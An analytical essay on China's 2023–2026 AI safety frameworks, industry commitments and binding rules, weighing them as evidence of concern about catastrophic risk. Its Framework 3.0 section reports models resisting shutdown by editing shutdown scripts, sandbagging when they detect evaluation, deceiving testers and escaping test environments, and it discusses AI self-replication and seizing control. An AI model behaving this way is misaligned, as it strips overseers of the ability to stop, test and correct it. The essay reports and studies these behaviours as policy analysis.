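# Chinese AI safety institutions of 2023–2025 as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk

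## The three Chinese initiatives and the claim made about them

Between September 2024 and September 2025, Chinese standards bodies, companies and research institutions produced three initiatives on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), one of which has already gone through a second edition. They drew attention abroad because parts of them deal with catastrophic risk: the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for instance through mass-casualty weapons or through AI that people can no longer control. Several writers have concluded that China shared a Western worry and that the United States, busy talking about a race, failed to respond. In order of date, the initiatives are:

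- September 2024: TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and suggested countermeasures from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's AI standards.
- December 2024: the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), in which 17 companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among them, promised such things as safety teams and rigorous testing of their models.
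- February 2025: the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions whose main function, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), is to represent China in international conversations about AI.
- September 2025: Framework 2.0, a substantial revision of the first framework, which, as Lin reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), the government drafted together with research organisations and leading companies.

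### Who issued them, and with what force

Two branches of the Chinese state are responsible for most of this. The first is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC guided the work on the framework. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but on AI it works under the CAC. It released Framework 2.0 jointly with China's computer emergency response centre, another CAC body.

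The company commitments come from the other branch, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also evaluates AI models, sits under MIIT. CAICT runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the consortium that issued the commitments. CnAISDA does not fit neatly into either branch. Its members include CAICT but also Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government, if any, is in charge of it.

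Neither the CAC nor MIIT exists to prevent catastrophes. Control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and MIIT oversees industry. Both institutions added catastrophic risk to the work they were already doing, though this does not make their documents insincere.

The documents also differ in legal force. Regulations rank highest and bind companies. China adopted one on recommendation algorithms in 2021, one on deepfakes in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. Technical standards, some of which are also binding, rank below regulations and specify in detail what a developer should test, label or filter. The framework ranks lowest. DataGuidance, a service for compliance lawyers, classes Framework 1.0 as general guidance, not as a mandatory law or a national standard. The commitments are voluntary promises by companies and fall outside this hierarchy.

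Guidance can become a formal standard or rule, though, and in China it often does so quickly. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0 was released, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 was looking for organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer therefore treat the framework as a preview of possible rules. This seems right, but a risk can appear in the framework and never reach a standard.

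### Anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" often suggests accidents with very capable systems, up to and including human extinction. *Anquan* can mean that, but it can also mean protecting a model from hackers, keeping personal data secret, or suppressing politically sensitive text.

Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". TC260's own English version of the 2024 document has "Safety" in the title. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" in its report on the same document, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). In the Communist Party's reform programme of July 2024, the leadership set the goal of an *anquan* supervision system for AI. Singer and colleagues translate this as a "safety" system, while other analysts write of "security" oversight. The context is ambiguous.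 The goal appears near pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests large-scale danger, but the official explanation of the programme referred to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations.

The tests that accompany Chinese standards show how broadly the word *anquan* can be applied. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample safety questions that a key body in drafting one such standard helped write. Some test for awareness that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December commitments contributed to these standards. An engineer at one of those companies could work on AI *anquan* without dealing with any questions about biological weapons.

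None of this is unique to China or meant to deceive. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that a Chinese translation could correctly omit because Chinese uses the same word for both. But this ambiguity makes the title of a Chinese document, or the number of such documents, weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. One has to look at which risks a document lists and what it requires anyone to do about them.

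### The starting point in 2023

The three initiatives build on two texts from the autumn of 2023. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 18 October that Xi Jinping had introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that day at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of China's partners in infrastructure and trade. The foreign ministry's full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which China's science ministry had demanded in similar words in 2021. The text also proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk and working together against misuse by terrorists.

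Much of the rest is diplomacy. The ministry called for equal emphasis on development and security, a stronger voice for developing countries, and discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It opposed "forming exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The target was presumably the United States, which had imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The text does not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential."

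The second text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does use the word "catastrophic". The British government held this first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and, amid controversy, invited China. China and the United States both signed the declaration, as did 26 other countries and the European Union. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The signatories saw in such models "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of it. They were most worried about biotechnology and cybersecurity.

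So the Chinese government had endorsed language on catastrophic harm almost a year before Framework 1.0, but this committed it to little. The signatories resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act", and recognised that national approaches might differ. At the time, *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight* (Henshall, 2023) treated China's presence as significant and its cooperation with the United States as an open question.

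The three initiatives are connected to these two texts in different ways. At a TC260 standards conference held in the week of the Bletchley summit, the CAC official Gao Lin proposed using Xi's Initiative to guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. TC260 later stated in the opening lines of Framework 1.0 that it had written the framework to implement the Initiative. The commitments and CnAISDA, by contrast, adapt foreign precedents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the commitments as closely mirroring the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which AI companies meeting in Seoul promised to publish risk thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed them. At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies charged with reducing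 risks from AI, which prompted a group of well-connected Chinese experts to want one too.

The framework belongs to a Chinese diplomatic programme that began two weeks before the Bletchley summit, which makes it harder to argue that China made a single turn toward Western concerns. But TC260 included risks in the framework that the Initiative doesn't mention, such as AI helping amateurs with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

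### The claim in four steps

The best-known version of the claim is by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, after the Trump administration had published its AI Action Plan, they argued that China was not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that China was taking "meaningful steps on governance and safety" and had a "strong appetite for cooperation on risks". Their evidence included the launch of CnAISDA. In August 2025 Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, made a similar case in TIME in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, calling the absence of talks between the two governments "a missed opportunity". From the Chinese side, Xiao complained in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation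 Still Matters* (2026) that people often overlook China's openness to dialogue.

Others put more weight on the American side. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the journalist Yi-Ling Liu blamed technology companies for a narrative that undermines cooperation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. These sources are not fully independent of one another, because Liu's article draws on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same point.

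Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. The Chinese documents express concern about catastrophic risk.
2. People with power in China share that concern.
3. China was ready to act on it together with the United States.
4. American race rhetoric, the public argument that the United States must beat China to advanced AI, is why this was not taken up.

No single writer here presents the argument as a series of four steps, and some would put it more gently. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke grant that China's approach is imperfect and that real obstacles exist. They claim only that there is far more room for cooperation than people often understand. But the conclusion that America passed up a willing partner in preventing catastrophe depends on all four steps.

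Anyone can check the first by reading the documents. For the second, Tse cites an April 2025 Politburo study session, at which the party leadership under Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a national emergency plan that lists AI safety beside pandemics and cyberattacks. These are better evidence than an expert's speech because they come from the people in charge. Tse also mentions the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, but the problem with *anquan* applies here too, since a product can break Chinese rules without posing any catastrophic risk.

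The second step has a problem that is easy to miss in the argument about racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon. This helps explain why China is not racing, but it also gives those advisers less reason to fear losing control of such a system in the near future. The danger of AI-assisted weapons, however, does not depend on AGI. Singer and colleagues find the experts behind CnAISDA apparently sincere, but think the government backed the body mainly to have a part in global discussions. At the China Media Project, a critic replied more bluntly that dismay at the Trump administration "does not make Zhongnanhai's rhetoric more sincere" (Zhongnanhai is the leadership's compound in Beijing).

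Disputes of this kind depend on costly signals, which are acts that an actor would be unlikely to take without the concern it professes. Holding back a profitable model because it had failed a test for weapons knowledge would be a much costlier signal than signing the Bletchley Declaration, which required China to give up very little.

The third step concerns readiness to do something specific, and a general welcome for dialogue falls short of that. Sheehan and Singer judge that Framework 2.0 does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. But the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI risk in May 2024, and in September of that year officials on both sides hinted at a second round, which did not take place under President Biden. The two governments said only in 2026, after a two-year halt, that they would resume the talks, according to a September column in Jewish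 World Review.

That chronology also bears on the fourth step, because the talks lapsed before the Trump administration took office and so its language cannot have caused the lapse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, however, trace the race framing back into the Biden years. Some direct testimony indicates that the rhetoric did harm. Liu recounts that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told the American scholar Samm Sacks that the Action Plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. Other obstacles included US policy and the Chinese leadership's own priorities. The United States had restricted chip exports, blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, and taken part in a network of safety institutes that excluded Chinese institutions. The Chinese leadership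 had put economic growth through AI first.

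## The AI Safety Governance Framework of the standards committee

The framework is the most detailed of the three initiatives, and it has covered two catastrophic risks since its first edition. One is the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Naming a risk takes a committee little effort, so it also matters where the framework discusses these risks and what remedies it proposes. Both are easy to check in Framework 1.0, which ends with a table that pairs every risk with its remedies.

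### How Framework 1.0 is built

TC260 opens the framework with competing principles. One is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the next is to take the prevention of AI safety risks "as the starting point and ultimate goal". The committee later adds national sovereignty, security and development interests. It does not explain which of these takes priority when they conflict.

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists 26 risks in two groups of 13. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, such as models whose reasoning nobody can trace, poisoned training data or backdoors in software. "Application" risks come from what people do with AI, and the framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. It then sets out 21 technical countermeasures, ten governance measures and 35 short guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

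The table at the end of the framework lists the clause numbers of the technical countermeasures for each risk, but it assigns governance measures to whole blocks of risks. For example, an office worker pasting a secret into a chatbot and an AI taking power from humanity are both application risks, so they get the same five governance measures: graded management of AI systems, traceability, the training of specialists, public education with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation.

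### The catastrophic entries and their neighbours

In its entry on weapons, TC260 writes that AI could greatly reduce the capability non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". The list omits radiological weapons. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The framework places it among real-world risks, directly after an entry on ordinary crime that mentions gambling and drugs.

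The framework lists loss of control last among its 26 risks. It appears under ethical risks, after discrimination and an entry on how AI might transform traditional views of employment, fertility and education. A single sentence describes a future in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". A laboratory could test for some of this behaviour, but self-awareness, which the same sentence includes, is a much vaguer idea.

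Framework 1.0 uses the phrase "loss of control" itself in a different entry, on faults in systems such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where it means little more than a malfunction. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary distinguishes between a system that stops following its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage the system. A self-driving car that crashes because of a fault could fit the first description. How often the phrase appears in Chinese documents is therefore a misleading measure of concern about catastrophic risk.

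Several neighbouring entries concern the security of the Chinese state and its industry. The entry on harmful content lists "ideological security" alongside citizens' lives and property. Another covers "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread fake news, interfere in other countries' internal affairs and influence public debate through social media bots. A third covers the risk that technology barriers and export restrictions imposed by "certain countries" could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, in wording close to that of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The same catalogue of AI *anquan* risks therefore includes both American export controls and amateur bioweapons.

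| Risk in Framework 1.0 | Where TC260 filed it | Technical countermeasures in the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Ethical risks | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| Misuse for weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons | Real-world risks | Limits on services and on features open to abuse; tracing of end use |
| Cognitive warfare | Cognitive risks | Regulation of untruthful outputs; limits on profiling users; research on testing AI-generated content |
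| Harmful or ideologically dangerous content | Cyberspace risks | Protection of running models against tampering |
| Supply cut-offs through foreign export restrictions | Risks from AI systems | Attention to the security of the supply chain; repair of flaws in hardware and software |

The AI Safety Governance Framework does not rank its 26 risks or estimate how likely they are. The number of catastrophic risks (two) and the position of loss of control (last) are therefore weak evidence of the committee's priorities.

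### Following two risks to their countermeasures

The row for uncontrollable AI lists only one clause, 4.2.4(b). In it, TC260 recommends "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health.

The clause does not cover a model that learns to copy itself onto outside servers while a company is still training it, because the company is not a government department and nobody has yet applied the model in a key sector. If a ministry later adopted the model, the clause would apply to the ministry's installation. Staff could presumably switch that installation off, but copies elsewhere would keep running. The recommendation makes sense for an AI system that fails in a hospital or a power grid, but it does little about an AI that seizes control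 from humans. The framework also includes the same clause in its response to the disruption of traditional social order, which suggests that the clause was not written with a takeover in mind.

Other parts of the document are relevant to control. It says developers should create "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with human values, and users in key sectors should ensure that AI operates under human authorisation. It also calls for research into explaining AI decisions and for emergency plans and drills, but its table lists these two measures under other groups of risks.

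The most promising passage is in the measure on graded management, which does apply to loss of control. The committee proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and requiring that they have safety protection from design onwards. This could apply to a frontier model while a company is still building it. But the committee does not give a number for the threshold, name an agency to keep the register or list grounds for refusing a system.

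The table lists two countermeasures for weapons misuse. Providers should limit a service to what the user's situation requires and cut features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing the end use of their systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. In the part on data, the committee also wants developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, but the table lists this measure under improper training content and data leaks, not under weapons misuse. This may be an oversight, or the drafters may have thought of weapons data partly as secrets that a model could give away.

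The filter keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model during training, and end-use tracing catches dangerous customers once the model is in service. Both measures have gaps. Much of the biology that helps someone make a weapon also helps someone develop a vaccine, so a strict filter would make the model worse at legitimate work and a lenient one would let through a lot of dangerous knowledge. Tracing works only if the company runs the model on its own servers, so it fails once people can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and run it themselves.

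The committee advises developers to test their models regularly, with clear objectives and varied data, and to write detailed reports with plans for improvement. But it doesn't mention testing for weapons knowledge, and it sets no result at which a developer should hold a model back. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments four months earlier had promised to set such thresholds.

The framework's thin entries on these two risks are weak evidence that TC260 did not take them seriously. The row on harmful content also lists only one technical countermeasure, against tampering with a running model, yet the Chinese government clearly cares about politically harmful content and controls it through binding regulation. Inclusion in the framework is also weak evidence that a risk is a priority if no binding regulation addresses it.

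### What Framework 2.0 changed

Framework 2.0 explains in its preface that a new edition was needed after only a year because breakthroughs in AI had been "beyond expectation" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). This referred to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small, capable open models that made AI far easier to deploy.

They kept the overall structure and enlarged nearly every part of it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* singles out the new third group of risks as one of the most important changes. These "derivative" risks are the effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes Framework 1.0 as already having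 this group, but the 2024 text has only two.)

Among the catastrophic entries, the passage on weapons grew the most. The drafters now refer to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to the text Jiang quotes, developers often train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons, and some systems also have retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up outside documents while it answers. Extremists or terrorists could use both to learn how to make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb such knowledge in training.

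The framework's countermeasures did not advance as much as its description of the risk. One that Sheehan and Singer quote, excluding sensitive data on these weapons from training, is worded almost the same as in 2024. If broad datasets inevitably contain some dangerous knowledge, filtering can only reduce it, and filtering the training data does not affect documents that the model retrieves later.

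The description of loss of control changed little. The drafters still list AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. They added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, and now warn of systems "vying with humanity for control". The countermeasures, however, became much more concrete. Sheehan and Singer found that "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations had replaced emergency controls in key sectors. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when something goes wrong, and one-click control presumably lets an operator halt it immediately.

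A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. It recommends building a control system into the critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The governance principles at the front now also include preventing loss of control, which they did not mention in Framework 1.0. Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" ultimate human control, but that word is too strong because the framework is not binding. Switches also work only on a system that stays where its operators put it and does not interfere with them, whereas the system in the framework's own scenario escapes and interferes.

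Before Framework 2.0, Chinese developers had released many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the government had generally supported them. Framework 1.0 listed flaws that spread when someone builds on another company's model, but it also called for making AI technologies available as open source. Framework 2.0 added a warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. They find the countermeasure "unsatisfying", since the framework only recommends better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to the next. This would not stop anyone from deliberately removing a downloaded model's safeguards.

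The later edition is more explicit about most risks, including those that have nothing to do with catastrophe. The first edition had a vague remark about changing views on employment, but in the later one the drafters predicted a marked fall in demand for traditional labour. They also added the electricity, land and water that data centres use, and users' emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots.

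Framework 2.0 also has a scheme for grading risks by application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. For example, a simple chatbot that recommends shoes would rank low, while a highly capable system that helps run a national power grid would rank near the top. Framework 1.0 had only proposed grading systems by their features, functions and applications.

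Of the scheme's three factors, the level of intelligence is the one that matters for catastrophic risk, because it concerns what a model can do, whoever uses it. The other two depend on use, and a frontier model still in the laboratory has no users. The drafters also left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their own fields. Health and finance regulators can judge a diagnostic tool or a credit model, but they are not well placed to judge what a general-purpose model might do before anyone has applied it in their fields. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

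The guidelines changed more in form than in substance. The drafters first arranged them by who should follow them, but the new edition arranges them by stage, from research through deployment and operation to use. Framework 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, including one on the ability to return to an earlier version of a model. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the new edition and cites this ability as an example of its greater detail. The governance measures include a more important recommendation, to establish an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer consider this notable, partly because the science of measuring AI risks is still immature in China and elsewhere.

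### Framework 3.0

TC260's third edition, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026, again during the national cybersecurity week. It goes further on catastrophic risk than either earlier text. The preface says that AI is showing signs of accelerating itself, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will escape human foresight and control. The statement of principles proposes studying shared norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The English text of Framework 1.0 does not contain the word "catastrophic".

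The most telling change in the framework is its classification of misbehaviour by models. The 2024 version classed AI slipping out of human control as a future ethical risk. Version 3.0 still lists the general risk of losing control of AI among the derivative risks, but it also has an entry on unexpected behaviour in the section on models' own flaws, next to hallucination. According to the framework, a model may, to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities and refuse instructions.

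A box beside this entry recounts cases from industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to carry on with the task. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt AI, and on whether safety tests are valid. This conclusion is also the best objection to the same committee's one-click control from the year before.

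These passages are better evidence of concern than anything in Framework 1.0. Listing self-aware AI as a risk takes no expertise, but to describe how a model tampers with its shutdown script, the drafters had to follow the technical literature on loss of control and accept that some of the behaviour in it is already happening. They also wrote a separate framework, nine pages long in the Chinese version, for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

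The framework still contains an entry attributing supply cut-offs to foreign export controls, and innovative development is still its first task. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes.

Framework 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessors. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing companies. In a longer version of the same interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer adds that the new edition sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. If so, its guidance sets clearer limits than Framework 2.0 did.

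In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that regular professional testing still had to be put in place for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Only the last of these has much to do with catastrophic misuse. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

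### Who drafted it

TC260 led the work on the first edition of the framework and, according to Geopolitechs, gathered input from across the AI community to produce a framework that companies would accept. China's computer emergency response centre organised the work on the second edition. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgments include the country's most influential technical organisations close to government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

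TC260 itself organised the drafting of the third edition. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on Xinhua's Chinese website, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre as participants, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. The CAC again guided the work.

Because the framework had so many contributors, its text probably reflects what a wide circle of Chinese experts was willing to put its name to. This supports the argument that concern is shared, since the passages on catastrophic risk are unlikely to come from one official's personal interest. But the acknowledgments page doesn't show who pushed for which entry, and a long list of risks can easily include everyone's concerns. For example, a company that would resist a binding test for weapons knowledge has little reason to object to a sentence about the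 risk.

### Domestic or foreign readers

Sheehan and Singer ask whether the CAC and TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for foreigners or for Chinese ministries and developers, and find evidence on both sides. The framework's passages on catastrophic risk could be diplomacy if it was written mainly for foreigners, but the framework is more likely to reflect what the two bodies think and plan to do if they wrote it for a Chinese audience.

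The drafters linked the framework to Xi's international initiative, published an official English translation of each edition and called for some cooperation between countries, such as sharing information on new threats. State media also emphasised cooperation to foreign readers. Lin's article on the English-language site of the newspaper Science and Technology Daily had a headline about "global collaboration". When the second edition came out, an official of the emergency response centre said it would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the CAC announcement.

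But the CAC released the document at a domestic event. At the United Nations General Assembly the following week, China instead presented a vague plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. The first edition had also led to Chinese technical standards, and most of the text is instructions for people who build or run AI systems in China. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the document is mainly for a domestic audience, and that it also serves to show other countries a worked-out Chinese approach.

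This seems the better reading, and Framework 3.0 fits it. The CAC again released the framework during the cybersecurity week, this time in Jinan, and there is again an English version. Its nine pages on managing agents suggest that it was not written only for diplomats. Some potential foreign readers also work with the committee in China. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Siemens belong to a TC260 working group on AI security standards.

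Geopolitechs also suggests that the CAC uses the yearly framework to keep its influence while it holds off on more binding law. The agency did not rush to follow its generative AI rules with more, and the government as a whole had grown more cautious about regulating AI. Keeping influence is a domestic purpose, but it gives the agency a reason to cover every risk that people are discussing, whether or not it intends to act on it.

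Writing the framework for a domestic audience also does not prove sincere concern about catastrophe. The labelling standards that Sheehan and Singer cite show that Chinese officials use the framework, but only for a risk that the government was already regulating. The entries on catastrophic risks are the ones most likely to please foreign readers who worry about AI safety, so the drafters could have written those entries partly for them and most of the text for Chinese companies. The material in version 3.0 on shutdown and the deception of testers makes this less likely, since it is addressed to people who test models.

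The international cooperation TC260 proposed in 2024 was multilateral. TC260 repeated the calls in Xi's initiative for a United Nations institution and a stronger voice for developing countries. It also proposed working through APEC, the G20 and BRICS, building closer ties with Belt and Road countries and the Global South, and studying an AI safety governance alliance. The United States belongs to APEC and the G20, but TC260 did not propose talks between the two leading AI powers.

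Chinese commentators give catastrophic risks more prominence than the documents do. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong as writing that it had brought existential risks, such as AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, "into policy considerations", although the first edition had already included both weapons and uncontrollable AI. Hong also wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival. But Jiang reports that Hong praised the same document as a "China solution" to global governance, so Hong was promoting it as well as analysing it.

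Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, went further in a commentary that Jiang summarises, describing a "major leap" in the logic of governance from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, with the long-term survival of humanity among the things to protect. The CAC published the commentary on its website, so the regulator was evidently content for Chinese readers to see human survival described as a purpose of AI policy, which a speech at a foreign conference could not show. Sheehan and Singer consider such commentaries useful for understanding how influential scholars interpret a text, but an imperfect guide to what the government will do with it.

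At least one expert, Wen, read the project differently. Summing up the three editions for state television in September 2026, Wen described a progression from technical flaws to jobs and ethics, and then to agents whose actions affect the physical world. In the excerpts China Daily published, Wen spoke of winning users' trust and balancing safety with innovation, but did not mention weapons or human survival.

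## What China's binding AI rules require

By law, a Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public must control what the chatbot writes, protect personal data and label the images and video it generates. No binding rule in force in November 2026 appears to require the company to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it resists being shut down. An October 2026 rule on exports comes closest to doing so.

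### Who has to file

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model.

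Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The regulation does not define this phrase, but it concerns influence over the public rather than the model's capability. A weak chatbot open to everyone presumably qualifies. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company can use a much more capable model in its own laboratory without an assessment or filing. The takeover that the framework describes could therefore begin before the developer has to file.

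The regulation also seems not to cover the release of open weights. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Tse's consultancy, Concordia AI, summarises a *Science* article by Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including one from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek. They wrote that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt both research and the open-sourcing of models. On this reading, a developer can publish a model's weights without filing, and filing is required only when someone runs the model as a public service in China. They acknowledged that misuse of open models might bring "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with frontier models. The lead drafters of two proposals for a Chinese AI law helped write the article, so people close to the legislative debate know about this gap.

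### What the regulators test

The Interim Measures say little about the procedure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, fills in the main steps from the accounts of a Chinese consulting company and other analysts:

1. The model goes through a safety and security assessment, which tests it on a bank of questions about the risks in a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024.
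2. The company gives the cyberspace regulators access to the model before release, so that they can verify how it performs.
3. The provincial regulator and the national one must both approve.

Concordia AI compares this to a licensing regime, although on paper it is only an assessment and a filing.

The tests cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and other domestic concerns. These categories closely match Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, advocates terrorism or spreads false information. Zou and Zhang, legal and media scholars, also find that the regulation is aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. TC260's technical document refers to "long-term risks", such as models that deceive people or replicate themselves, and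 to misuse in cyberattacks and biology, but nothing in Concordia AI's description of the filing suggests that companies have to test for them.

A provider would probably still be breaking the law if its chatbot gave a terrorist a recipe for nerve gas. Article 4 bans content that endangers national security, and Article 14 obliges providers to act against users who break the law, and to report them, once they discover the problem. But the rules don't require anyone to check beforehand whether the model can produce such a recipe.

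If either regulator withholds approval, the company cannot complete the filing that the law requires. The Interim Measures do not set a pass mark or specify how often a company may try again. Once a service is running, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Regulators can inspect the service and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms. For violations, they apply the penalties in the existing laws on cybersecurity and data. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service. A company whose service is suspended keeps the model and can continue training it.

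The number of filings has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted 238 services filed in 2024, for a total of 302 by the end of that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies therefore completed more filings in those ten months than in all of 2025. Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter procedure with local regulators, for products that call a model someone else has already filed. These figures count only successes, so they do not show how many models failed or why.

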